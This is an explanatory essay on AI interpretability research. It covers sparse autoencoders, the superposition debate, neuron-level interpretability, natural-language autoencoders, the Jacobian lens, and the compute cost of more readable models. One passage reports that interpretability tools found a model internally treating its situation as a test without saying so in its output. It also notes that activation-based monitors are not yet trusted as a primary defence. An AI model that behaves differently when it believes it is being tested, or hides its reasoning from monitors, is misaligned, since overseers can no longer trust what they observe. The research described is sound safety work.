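Developers who train the most capable model they can and explain it afterwards lose no capability, but their explanation may be incomplete. Many attempts have used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity at one layer as a short list of active features. Researchers can test how much it misses by replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that doing this at a single layer usually made the model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, which makes the conversion from performance to compute uncertain.

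The standard reason for using a second network is superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts together so that it can store more of them than it has neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

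Cammarata also reports that almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret at first, but that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to between 99% and 100%, with the same model size and training data. In this case, readability had no apparent downside. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

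According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the leading models is still unexplained. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how more than a million of them combine to produce an answer. PoE-World's rules had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

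Individual neurons are useful for some practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that they detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. It also found that neurons can be used to change a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. Those methods are a fairly weak baseline, however. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. It also notes that much of the field's research uses small models and simplified tasks, so the findings may not apply to realistic ones.

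Two leading interpretability teams no longer aim mainly for a full explanation of how a network works. Google DeepMind's team announced its shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey announced Anthropic's in December 2026. Anthropic's team had hoped to break a network into interpretable parts and describe how those parts produce its behaviour, but a complete account proved difficult. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case better tools would not be enough to explain them fully.

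Lindsey finds it more tractable to translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the language model. One copy describes the activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activity. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped them find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

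The Jacobian lens, which needs less computation, uses one fixed linear calculation per layer to list the concepts a model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate model activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can show what a model is considering without explaining how it will act in a new situation.

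### Costs measured only on small models

The findings that sparse transformers need more compute and that named concepts raise perplexity, along with Coconut's results, all come from networks about the size of GPT-2 or smaller. Steerling-8B is larger, but Barbiero and colleagues did not compare it with an opaque model trained on the same data. Kirchner and colleagues measured the legibility tax only on grade-school mathematics. But written reasoning has improved some of the largest models, and Cammarata reports similar neuron results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

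Small differences in scaling exponents could greatly change how much extra compute a readable model needs. Suppose it needs 100 times as much compute as an opaque model to reach the same performance at the starting budget, and the opaque model's compute then grows a million times. If both have an exponent of 0.15, the multiple stays at 100. If the readable model's exponent is 0.14, the multiple rises to about 270, and if it is 0.10, to 100,000. If the readable model has the higher exponent, the multiple shrinks, as it did for equivariant networks on molecular forces. Gao and colleagues found that wider sparse networks improve the trade-off, which is encouraging but does not establish which exponent sparse models have.
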